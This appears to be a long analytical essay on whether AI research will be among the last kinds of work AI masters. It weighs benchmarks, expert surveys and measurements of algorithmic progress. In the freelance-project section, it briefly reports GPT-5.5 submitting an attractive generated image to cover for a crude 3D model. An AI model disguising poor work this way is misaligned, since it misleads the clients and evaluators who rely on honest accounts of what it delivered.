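FrontierML, a test from the company Synthetic Sciences, gives AI agents 25 research problems and 12 hours for each. The agents devise their own experiments and metrics. All five models in the first round fell short of the target, according to Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026).

### Measuring research taste

Few tests isolate research taste. One way to measure it is to ask which of two research ideas will work better. Wen, Si and colleagues did this in 2025 with pairs of methods whose results had already been published. OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, but a version of GPT-4.1 that they trained on 6,000 such pairs and allowed to search earlier papers was right 77% of the time. On language-processing questions, it scored 64%, against 49% for human experts.

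This suggests that AI can learn some kinds of taste from examples, and that people's taste may be worse than they think. But the test gives the model two ideas that somebody already thought worth publishing. Researchers usually have to come up with the ideas themselves, and most of the bad ones never appear in a paper.

TastEval, another benchmark, has models design experiments to improve some outcome, such as how well a fine-tuned model does a particular task (Todd, 2026, *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*). A model with better taste chooses more informative experiments and reaches the same performance with less computation. Progress on TastEval sped up around the start of 2026.

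This is closer to what researchers do, but TastEval still relies on an automatic score. It measures how efficiently a model searches for a better result, not whether the model can tell which results would be worth having. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues failed mostly at this kind of judgement, since they didn't recognise that their papers weren't worth publishing. Taste probably consists of several skills, and AI may learn some of them years before others.

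### Whether the gap is growing

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They think this matters because most evaluations of progress towards recursive self-improvement use verifiable tasks. All three worked on the experiment with unpublished papers, and they plan to repeat such tests regularly.

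In 2026, agents beat or approached strong human results on many tasks with automatic scores but failed at open-ended research. The results so far are better evidence that the gap between the two is large than that it is growing. A single round of tests can't show whether the gap has widened, but the repeated tests should.

Todd replies that people often confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify. In one of his examples, models and experts rate the same arguments in philosophy and AI safety. If the trend since 2023 continued, then in the first half of 2028 models would agree with the experts as well as the experts agree with each other. METR's ratings of how well models design evaluations also rose noticeably within a year. Todd concedes that research taste may be improving more slowly than most skills.

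Both sides could be right. Suppose AI's ability doubles every 3.6 months on verifiable tasks and every 12 months on open-ended ones. Over a year, the first grows tenfold and the second twofold. Open-ended ability improves quickly, but it grows only as much in that year as verifiable ability does in 3.6 months, so it falls another 8.4 months behind. A two-year lag would stay at two years only if both abilities grew at similar rates. The disagreement therefore depends on how fast AI is improving at open-ended research, which nobody has yet measured well.

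### Replacing taste with many attempts

AI may not need good taste if it can try enough ideas. Clark doubted in May 2026 that AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that AI research seldom needs them. Researchers mostly take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks and fix it. Much of the remaining work is running variations on earlier experiments, and a program can choose the variations. Largely for this reason, he saw a more than 60% chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028.

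One of his examples is an Anthropic project on using a weaker model to help train a stronger one. People chose the research direction, and a team of agents then proposed methods and tested them against a score. The agents' methods beat the one Anthropic's researchers had designed, but only on a small scale, and they did not carry over to a model that Anthropic offers to customers.

Trying ideas at random makes economic sense when experiments are cheap. If one idea in 100 works, an agent that picks ideas at random needs 100 attempts on average to find one that works. A researcher whose ideas work one time in ten needs 10. If each experiment takes five minutes on one chip, the researcher saves only seven and a half hours of computing, which probably costs less than the researcher's time.

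The saving grows in proportion to the computation each experiment needs. OpenRSI, a project that is building more realistic tests for AI research agents, puts one run of its task on pre-training (a model's main training stage) at 18,432 hours on an H100 chip. That is about six times the chip time each agent in InnovationEval had for its whole project. Fable 5 ran 811 small experiments. The same number of runs at this size would occupy 10,000 H100 chips for about two months. Running them in parallel would take less time but the same amount of computation.

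Testing ideas on small models first avoids much of this cost, but deciding which small results to trust takes taste as well.

Extra attempts also help only if at least one of them contains a good idea. According to Ha, fully autonomous agents consider a narrow range of ideas and make short-sighted improvements to what they already have. A thousand versions of the same idea may be little more useful than ten. Running many agents with different instructions might widen the range, but the 936 agents in Maier's account worked on many topics and still produced few new ideas.

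When the goal is hard to measure, an agent has no reliable way to choose which of its attempts to keep. Developers could have AI reviewers score the attempts, and the experiment with unpublished papers gives some evidence that this might work. One agent's internal reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the human graders agreed. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether AI reviewers can substitute for taste would require giving them good papers too, including some whose value was not obvious at first.

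## Which kinds of work AI has mastered first

The claim that AI research will be among the last tasks AI masters compares it with other tasks, so AI's poor results in open-ended research support the claim only if AI does better at most other mental work. Forecasts from AI researchers support the claim. Test results so far mostly don't, though they are hard to compare because success means something different in each field.

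### What AI researchers expected

In 2016, 352 machine learning researchers answered the survey behind *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The third round, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report its results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The survey asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks when they will be able to do the same for every occupation. These are the years by which the combined forecasts give a 50% chance:

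| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate survey from 2019, which included some of the 2016 respondents and some new ones. It gave a forecast of 2060 for human-level AI.

The two columns should be close, since occupations are made up of tasks, but in 2023 they were 69 years apart. Grace and her co-authors don't know why. When people read "occupation", they may think of physical work or of employers adopting the machines, although the question told them to ignore adoption. Another change of wording had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of being able to do every task, and their answers averaged 17 years away. Others gave the chance that machines could do so by fixed dates, such as 20 years ahead,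 and their answers implied 34 years.

With effects this large, the dates mean little, but the order of tasks within one type of question may be more reliable. The 2023 survey asked about 39 tasks, and those involving AI research were spread across the order. Respondents expected AI to be able to download and fine-tune a language model by 2028, replicate a high-quality machine learning paper within 12 years, and research and write one within 19. The only two tasks they placed later were proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish (22 years) and solving long-standing open problems in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem (27 years).

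Respondents also named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become fully automatable. "Computer and Mathematical" jobs were named most often, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77. The respondents were AI researchers judging their own field, and they had just answered questions about AI researchers as an occupation, which may have brought that job to mind. Even so, most experts in 2023 seem to have accepted something like premise 3.

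The order that respondents predicted has not held up well. AI systems solved long-standing open problems in mathematics about three years after the survey, though respondents had expected this to take 27. They expected AI to wire a new house ten years before it solved such problems, but electricians still do that work. Experts have also been too cautious about programming, another kind of work that people find hard. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a set of very hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% on the problems from one calendar quarter soon after that survey closed.

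### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies one method to nine existing benchmarks. For each, METR estimated how long the tasks take people and calculated the models' time horizons. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to fit a curve of success against task length. For those, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as in its own software tasks, and calculated which horizon would produce the published score.

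In the first half of 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, competition mathematics and science questions, and those horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. A 50-fold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at one doubling every four months, computer use was just under two years behind.

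AI has improved more slowly at self-driving. METR measured how long Tesla's system could drive between failures and found that this doubled only about every 20 months. Over three years, a skill that doubles every 20 months improves about 3.5-fold, while one that doubles every four months improves about 500-fold. If kinds of work differ this much in their rates of improvement, AI can master one long before another, even if it starts out only slightly better at it.

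These horizons are now well out of date, and the method only works where tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This assumption is a version of premise 2, and METR found several places where it fails. On questions about videos, models did almost as well with long videos as with short ones. In SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance coding jobs, the amount a client paid for a job did not predict whether OpenAI's o1 could do it. METR's main comparison excludes benchmarks where human time barely predicted a model's success, so it makes the human order look more reliable than it is.

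### Freelance projects

Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* tests whether agents can finish jobs that clients have paid freelancers to do. It includes 240 projects from 23 kinds of work, including architecture, animation, data analysis and software. On average, a project took professionals about 25 hours and was worth about $580.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the test, in which an agent gets the client's brief and files, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. Human evaluators then compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The project counts as automated only if the agent's version is at least as good, so nearly finished work gets no credit.

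When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent automated six of the projects (2.5%). By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had automated 38 (15.8%), though Import AI (2026) reports 16.1%. Some of the improvement came from a better set-up, in which a second agent reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back until it accepts the result or the money runs out.

When AI fails, it is often because the work is poorly finished. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier AI attempts, but the prongs holding the stone looked unprofessional. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator to cover for a crude 3D model.

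Across 240 projects, agents were no less likely to succeed at those that take people longer, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons. A skilled professional can transcribe a piece of music quickly, but AI can't yet do it well enough. AI can finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours. Some projects take people a long time because they are tedious rather than difficult, but if agents learned tasks even roughly in the order people do, one would still expect some relationship between a project's length and an agent's chance of success.

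### Office work

OpenAI's GDPval tests models on single pieces of professional work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet, from 44 occupations. Experts in each occupation compare a model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in about 71% of comparisons. The same model automated 2.5% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

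Both tests are supposed to measure paid work, but differences between their tasks may explain the gap between 71% and 2.5%. Most GDPval tasks require the model to produce a document, and it receives everything it needs at the start. The freelance projects often require several kinds of files and skilled use of graphical software. Neither test covers a whole job. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect scores on both to rise as AI becomes more useful, but they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a profession.

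Epoch AI's tests on its own work are closer to a real job, because models have to find the context themselves. The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average. An employer would still have to redo or repair such work, and finding the faults can take as long as fixing them. In a later test by Hong, newer models also fell short of Epoch's standard for its staff.

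AI research seems to follow much the same pattern. Agents do well on well-defined pieces of research, but badly when they have to deliver a whole project to a professional standard. If Kirgis and colleagues had given their agents unpublished legal or architectural projects instead, the graders might well have rejected that work too.

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, give another reason to doubt that any office job will be far behind the rest. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well AI did more than 6,000 text-based tasks from O\*NET. Performance rose continuously across a broad range of tasks. They found little sign of sudden jumps in some areas while others stood still, which would be expected if AI mastered one narrow group of tasks at a time. If this broad progress continues, AI research could be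 the last text-based job AI masters and still come only shortly after the others. But the study covers only work that a language model can attempt in writing, so it leaves out the screen-based work where agents have struggled most.

### Using a computer

Erdil and Barnett expected computer use to be one of the skills that would hold back the automation of research, but models have improved at it a great deal. In 2025, METR noted that 75% of failures on OSWorld, the main test of computer use, came from inaccurate mouse clicks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026 with the model of that name, reports that the model scored 92.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests whether a model can find the right item on the screen of a professional program. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 76.9%.

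Using a computer takes more than clicking in the right place. On OSWorld 2.0, a harder version that sets tasks in ordinary software, Astra scored 72.6%, up from 65.7%. The score includes partial credit, so Astra completed fewer than 72.6% of the tasks, and it took about 40 minutes per task. On Agents' Last Exam, another test in OpenAI's computer-use group, it scored 59.3%.

The results on ARC-AGI-3 are more surprising. It is a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 17.8%, and GPT-6 Astra, one generation later, scored 99.9%. On 96% of levels, Astra needed no more actions than the human baseline. This is close to Besiroglu's test of playing an unfamiliar game to the end, though these games are far shorter than a commercial one. They require working out what to do in an unfamiliar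 setting, which is a large part of what he and Erdil meant by agency.

### Mathematics

Few people would call research mathematics easier than programming AI, since it takes years of training and only a small number of people ever do it well. But it involves no large codebase or training runs, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. AI should therefore have mastered mathematics late if difficulty for people determined the order, but early if ease of checking matters more.

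Mathematics is one kind of work AI mastered early. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of the FrontierMath benchmark of advanced math problems. Before its release, Astra had helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI announced two more results with it, both about the gaps between prime numbers. For over a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and Astra then helped lower it to 186. The other result concerns unusually large gaps, and improves a term in a bound that nobody had improved for more than 80 years.

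This is the clearest counterexample to premise 2 among paid mental work. An advocate of the late-task argument could reply that mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking, and that AI was answering questions people had already asked. This reply is fair and applies equally to AI research, but the advocate would then be defending the narrower claim that AI learns to choose good questions late in every field.

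### Robots

General models can now control robots, but they still fail many tasks a child could do. Moravec's paradox predicts this, and Tesla's slow progress on self-driving also fits the paradox.

A task is late if AI masters it after most other *mental* work, so slow progress in robotics doesn't affect whether AI research is early or late. It does affect how much the world will have changed by the time AI masters AI research. Builders, nurses, cooks and drivers do much of the world's work with their hands. If robots are far behind, AI could master all office work, including research, while most of those jobs stay much the same.

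### What employers have handed over

Software was among the first fields to change, measured either by what AI can do alone or by how much employers use it. These measures can differ, because employers may not have given AI a job it can do, and they may use it heavily for work it can't do alone.

In early 2025, Anthropic compared Claude conversations with the O\*NET list of tasks. Computer and mathematical occupations made up about 3% of American workers but 37% of the conversations. This gap exaggerates how much better AI was at their work than at other work, because programmers like new software tools and can install them without asking anyone. Usage has since spread much further. Generative AI has caught on faster than personal computers and the internet did, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts its adoption at about 53% of the population within three years of reaching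 the mass market. That figure includes people who use chatbots for personal tasks such as finding a recipe, so it is weak evidence about jobs.

Employment is a better measure of what work companies have handed over to AI, but it takes time to respond. Using American payroll records, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, with no similar fall among older developers. We would expect this pattern if AI took over the routine coding that companies used to give to beginners. Higher interest rates and heavy hiring during the pandemic could explain part of the fall, but they don't obviously explain why young workers in customer service, another job where AI is useful, saw a similar pattern.

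Cost also affects which kinds of work AI masters first. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) argues that many tasks already aren't valuable enough to justify paying for the most expensive models. For the freelance projects, the main obstacle seems to have been quality rather than cost. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 per project, and the average freelancer earned almost four times as much.

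### Whether software only looks early

Software could appear among the first kinds of work AI has mastered for two reasons. Developers train models heavily on code, which makes the models better at it. Software also has many automatic tests, which make success easier to see and may make it look greater than it is.

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in internal tests of different kinds of work. Astra scored 63.9% on database migrations, a common software job, up from 42.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores rose from 30.5% to 40.9% on data science and from 47.4% to 50.0% on design. The largest gain was in software, but the tests differ in difficulty, so the gains aren't strictly comparable.

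The order in which AI masters tasks also differs between companies. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee splits the Epoch Capabilities Index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software, 164 to 167. Kan and colleagues found that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra led their benchmark overall but was bad at software engineering. If tasks had a natural order of difficulty for machines, all the leading models should be strong and weak at roughly the same tasks.

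This first reason doesn't support the argument that AI research will be among the last tasks AI masters. AI has still mastered a field early even if heavy investment is the reason, and companies are investing in AI research for the same reasons. It does mean that the present order could change if companies invested as heavily in other fields.

The second reason suggests that part of software's lead isn't real. METR thinks that people may create benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect quick progress. Automatic grading can also be far too generous. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the freelance projects and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models. The judge then rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects acceptable, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, because it couldn't operate the professional software well enough to notice what was wrong.

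The gap between software and other work is smaller when both are judged by the same standard. OpenAI's agents had a 25% success rate on complex coding for inference software, which is not far from the 15.8% on freelance projects.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* is one attempt to compare different kinds of work on a single benchmark. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including software engineering, recursive self-improvement, law, finance and chip design, and specialist companies in each field helped write them. SemiAnalysis chose these fields because it expects advanced AI to be most valuable there, so the benchmark leaves out ordinary office work. When *GDPx* appeared in November 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 12% overall. No model is close to mastering this group of jobs, and AI research is only one of many kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

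AI has learned well-specified programming earlier than most office work, contrary to the late-task argument. The evidence suggests that AI is roughly as capable at open-ended AI research as at other demanding professions. AI research could still turn out to be the last task AI masters, but no existing test has ranked it last. The table's scores are on different scales, so a higher percentage in one row doesn't mean that AI is better at that kind of work.

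| Kind of work | What counts as success | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Correct answers on FrontierMath Tier 4; proofs of open problems | 97.6% (September 2026); several long-standing problems solved |
| Well-specified programming | Passing automatic tests | Half of tasks that take people up to 27 hours (November 2026) |
| AI research with a clear score | Matching or beating strong human results | Often achieved, mostly on small models |
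| Open-ended AI research | Approval by researchers who know the problem | Both papers rejected (2026) |
| Using a computer | Partial credit for tasks in OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% (September 2026) |
| Single professional documents | Experts rate the work at least equal to a professional's (GDPval) | About 71% (December 2025) |
| Tasks from Epoch AI's own work | Share of grading criteria met | 65% (October 2026); no model meets the staff standard |
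| Freelance projects | Evaluators rate the work at least equal to the freelancer's (Remote Labor Index) | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Driving | Time between failures | Doubling about every 20 months (2025) |
| Robot control by general models | Completing simple physical tasks | Many failures |

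## What the history of algorithmic progress suggests

We can't tell from the order in which AI masters tasks how much it will speed up research once it can do research. In Premise 4, advocates of late automation argue that algorithms have improved slowly and in small steps, so the first AI systems able to do AI research will speed it up only a little. But algorithms have improved faster than computer chips, and a few of the steps were large. It is also unclear how well human researchers' past progress predicts what a much larger workforce of machines would achieve.

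### Computation at fixed performance

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and finding how much computation a training run needs to reach it in different years. If that amount falls by a factor of *F* over a period *t*, the halving time *h* is

h = t × ln 2 / ln F

With a halving time of 8 months, the computation needed falls to an eighth in two years. A model that once took a month to train on 800 chips could then be trained in a month on 100. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip only doubles in about the same time.

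Researchers can also hold the computation fixed and measure how much the models improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks into one scale of capability, does both. One of its examples shows why comparing just two models can be misleading. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. The gap reflects the two companies' different methods rather than a fivefold improvement in algorithms in a month. In a trend based on a few models, such a difference can look like progress over time.

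### Measurements from 2013 to 2026

Katja Grace, who later led the surveys of AI researchers, made an early attempt to measure how much algorithms had improved in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). She gathered competition results and retrospective comparisons for logic solvers, board games (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. In many of these, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Chess programs, for example, had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for very roughly half of that. Progress was mostly smooth from year to year.

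Some of Grace's fastest examples were problems that people had chosen because progress on them was fast, so her figures may be too high for algorithms in general. Her machine learning data also came from just before neural networks became the dominant method in the field.

In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much computation it took to train later neural networks to match the accuracy of AlexNet, which won a major image-recognition contest in 2012. By 2019 the computation required had fallen 44-fold, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) recount in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. That is a halving about every 15 months. The test probably misses some progress, because researchers in 2019 were designing networks to beat AlexNet by a wide margin, not to match it with less computation.

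*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used data on 230 models to estimate how much computation newer methods saved. Its estimate relies on a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of text it learned from. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a given error fell about 22,000-fold, halving every eight or nine months. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives halving times of 8.4 months for language models and, from a later estimate, 9 months for image recognition.

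The 22,000-fold figure may be too high. Models with newer methods also tended to have more computation, so a statistical fit can attribute gains from the extra computation to the methods. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this might cut the estimate by a factor of ten. Even then, a 2,200-fold saving over 11 years would mean that the computation needed halved about every 12 months, compared with about every 9 months under the original figure.

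Estimates for recent models vary more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an improvement of roughly 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites about 6 times a year for modern models, and conservatively puts the growth of effective compute, which includes spending on chips, at about 10 times a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. Over two years, that range would reduce the computation needed for the same result by a factor of between 9 and 3,600.

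In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with methods and data from different years, and found a total saving of about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025. They used only public methods, so the estimate excludes whatever AI companies have kept secret.

| Source | Performance held fixed | Period | Fall in computation | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
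| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy at recognising images | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | About 15 months |
| Ho and colleagues | Language models' prediction error | 2012–2023 | 22,000-fold | 8–9 months |
| Patel and Han | Scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks | 2019–2025 | About 44-fold | About 13 months |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Equivalent performance | Recent years | 2–6 times a year | 5–12 months |
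| *The Closing Window* | A given level of capability | Recent years | 3–60 times a year | 2–8 months |

All of these rates are faster than Moore's law, so algorithms have not improved slowly. But Tadepalli finds that existing estimates of the rate of progress differ by a factor of ten, and that this rate is the largest source of uncertainty in his model of self-improving AI.

### A few changes that grew with scale

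A halving every eight months could come from hundreds of small improvements or from a few big ones. To find out which, Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how many times more computation it then needed to reach the same error. This multiple is the compute-equivalent gain. A new method that matches an old one with a tenth of the computation has a gain of 10.

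Most of the gains were small. Changes to the optimiser, to how the network keeps its internal numbers in range, and to how it represents word order each gave less than a twofold gain. The improvements also overlapped, so their combined gain over the LSTM, an older type of network, was 7.9-fold, less than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains. After adding improvements from other studies, Gundlach and colleagues could still explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale, far short of 22,000-fold.

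Much of the missing gain seems to come from the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, which Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer can process a whole passage at once, while an LSTM reads it one word at a time. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. In one comparison, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, but 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2017 suggests that an LSTM would have needed about 77 times as much.

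A little algebra shows how one invention can keep producing gains. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's error falls with computation *C* as aC^(−α) for the old method and bC^(−β) for the new one. The gain from switching is then

G(C) = k × C^(β/α − 1)

where *k* is a constant. If β equals α, the gain is the same at every scale. If β is 20% larger, the gain is proportional to C^0.2. The computation behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so *G* would rise by about a third every year even if nobody invented anything more.

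The other change that depended on scale corrected how developers divided computation between model size and training data. In 2020 OpenAI researchers advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models, but in 2022 DeepMind researchers found that developers should increase model size and training data equally. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scales, replacing LSTMs with early transformers produced a 352-fold gain and this rebalancing produced a 3.7-fold gain. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers can account for.

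These large numbers are extrapolations from very small models. The biggest had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), while the leading models of 2023 were thousands of times larger. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7-fold gain, about a fifth of all progress in their data on a logarithmic scale. The finding that the advantage grows with scale is more trustworthy than the 88%, because Gundlach and colleagues observed that growth within the range they tested.

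This affects what we can infer from the record about a future in which research labour grows much faster than the supply of chips. Part of past progress came from running old ideas on bigger computers, and extra researchers can't repeat that without the computers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the correction for this is small if companies compare their methods every year or so. In his invented example, a company trains a model in 2025 and uses three times as much computation in 2026. Matching the 2026 model with the 2025 methods would take 3.3 times the computation the company used in 2026, which looks like a 3.3-fold gain. But if the company tries its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it finds a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is modest over one year, but it could be most of the total gain over a decade in which training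 runs grow a million-fold.

### Small steps, leaps and Hanson's poll

The transformer is the obvious counterexample to Tomasik's claim that AI advances in tiny steps and to Hanson's view that architecture matters little. Yet it would have fitted Hanson's experience if he had encountered it while he worked in AI research, which he left in the early 1990s. Computers were so slow then that any advantage that grows with scale would have been tiny. The transformer's advantage was small in small models and grew as companies built bigger ones.

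Tomasik has fared better on another point. He thought that algorithms mattered less than the data they learned from, and quoted a slogan among data scientists, "More data is better data." Patel and Han tested a similar claim. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two effects were mostly independent, so multiplying them gives the total of about 44.

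Better data came largely from patient work. In 2019 a typical public dataset consisted of web pages that enough Reddit users had upvoted. By 2025 developers were extracting text from the whole web and training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. That fits Tomasik's picture of many modest improvements. But Patel and Han warn that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have little room for useless text. They also think better recipes mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible by keeping them from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Measurements of the computation saved at small scale don't capture that benefit.

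The reasoning models of 2024 are harder to explain as a series of tiny steps. Developers used reinforcement learning to train models to work through a problem at length before answering. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two models predicted text about equally well after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on a scale of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when these models arrived. Reinforcement learning was decades old, but it suddenly began to work well once the underlying models were good enough.

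From about 2012, Hanson also informally asked experienced AI researchers he met how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. They typically answered 5 to 10%, and hardly any had noticed an acceleration. At that pace, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

This forecast has proved very wrong for language and mathematics, where AI systems caught up with most experts within about fourteen years. It looks less wrong for robotics. The respondents knew how far their subfields had come, but they had no good way to judge how much remained. The extrapolation also relied on a constant pace of progress, shortly before companies began to increase computation about fourfold a year, or more than a million-fold in a decade.

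Premise 4 rests on the same kind of inference. People who had watched two decades of slow progress expected it to continue, and they were wrong because computation, one of the inputs to research, was about to grow enormously. If AI systems learn to do research, another input, labour, will grow enormously too.

### Why ideas get harder to find

Economists have found that many fields need ever more researchers to keep improving at the same rate. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, treats a field's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by the growth each of them produces. Moore's law held for decades, but keeping it going came to require 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate.

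AI research has used up some easy gains too. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and data. A company can do each only once. The same thing happened on a small scale in the nanoGPT speedrun, where the best agent worked for nearly nine days and made half its progress on the first day.

Tadepalli uses a standard equation from growth economics for this. If *A* is the level of technology and *R* the amount of research, then the growth rate of *A* is

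g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

The constant δ sets the overall pace. When λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another's efforts, so twice as much research yields less than twice the growth. The larger β is, the faster ideas get harder to find.

Under this equation, the same rate of progress can require very different growth in the number of researchers. Suppose efficiency, *A*, doubles every 8 months in two fields, and λ is 1 in both. In the first field, β is 1, so each doubling of efficiency halves each researcher's contribution to the growth rate, and the field has to double its workforce every 8 months to keep its pace. In the second, β is ¼, so the field needs twice as many researchers only after efficiency has risen 16-fold, which takes four doublings, or 32 months. The two fields look identical on a chart of efficiency, but the first needs its workforce to grow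 four times as fast.

Suppose AI suddenly gives each field ten times as much research labour, and the amount then stays constant. Progress in both fields speeds up tenfold, with efficiency doubling about every 24 days. The first field falls back to its old pace once efficiency has improved 10-fold, and the second once it has improved 10,000-fold. If λ were one half instead of 1, the initial speed-up would be about 3.2 times.

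The past rate of algorithmic progress alone can't tell us whether extra labour would bring a brief burst of progress or a long one. For AI, it at least suggests that ideas have been getting harder to find. Ho and colleagues found no clear slowdown after the transformer appeared, but leading companies' research staffs and budgets grew many times over in those years. If each researcher had stayed equally productive, progress should have sped up a lot. It is difficult to say how much harder ideas have become to find, because experiment compute grew along with the workforce and nobody has convincingly separated their effects.

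### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Until late 2026, outsiders had to reconstruct the progress of leading companies from published models and occasional hints. That November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's own record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, before later stages such as reinforcement learning. He argues that this is the key to understanding advances in AI, because the later stages mostly make use of what pretraining has produced.

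The measure is log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. Raschka (2026) explains how to calculate it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the token (a word or part of one) that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A loss of *L* therefore means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^(−L).

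OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the company's newest models below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to probabilities that are closer together than the models' abilities would suggest. GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37%, GPT-4 40%, and the model that produced the mathematical results 47%.

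Loss can therefore fall steadily while what models can do changes suddenly, so even if research does move in small steps, its consequences may be abrupt. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

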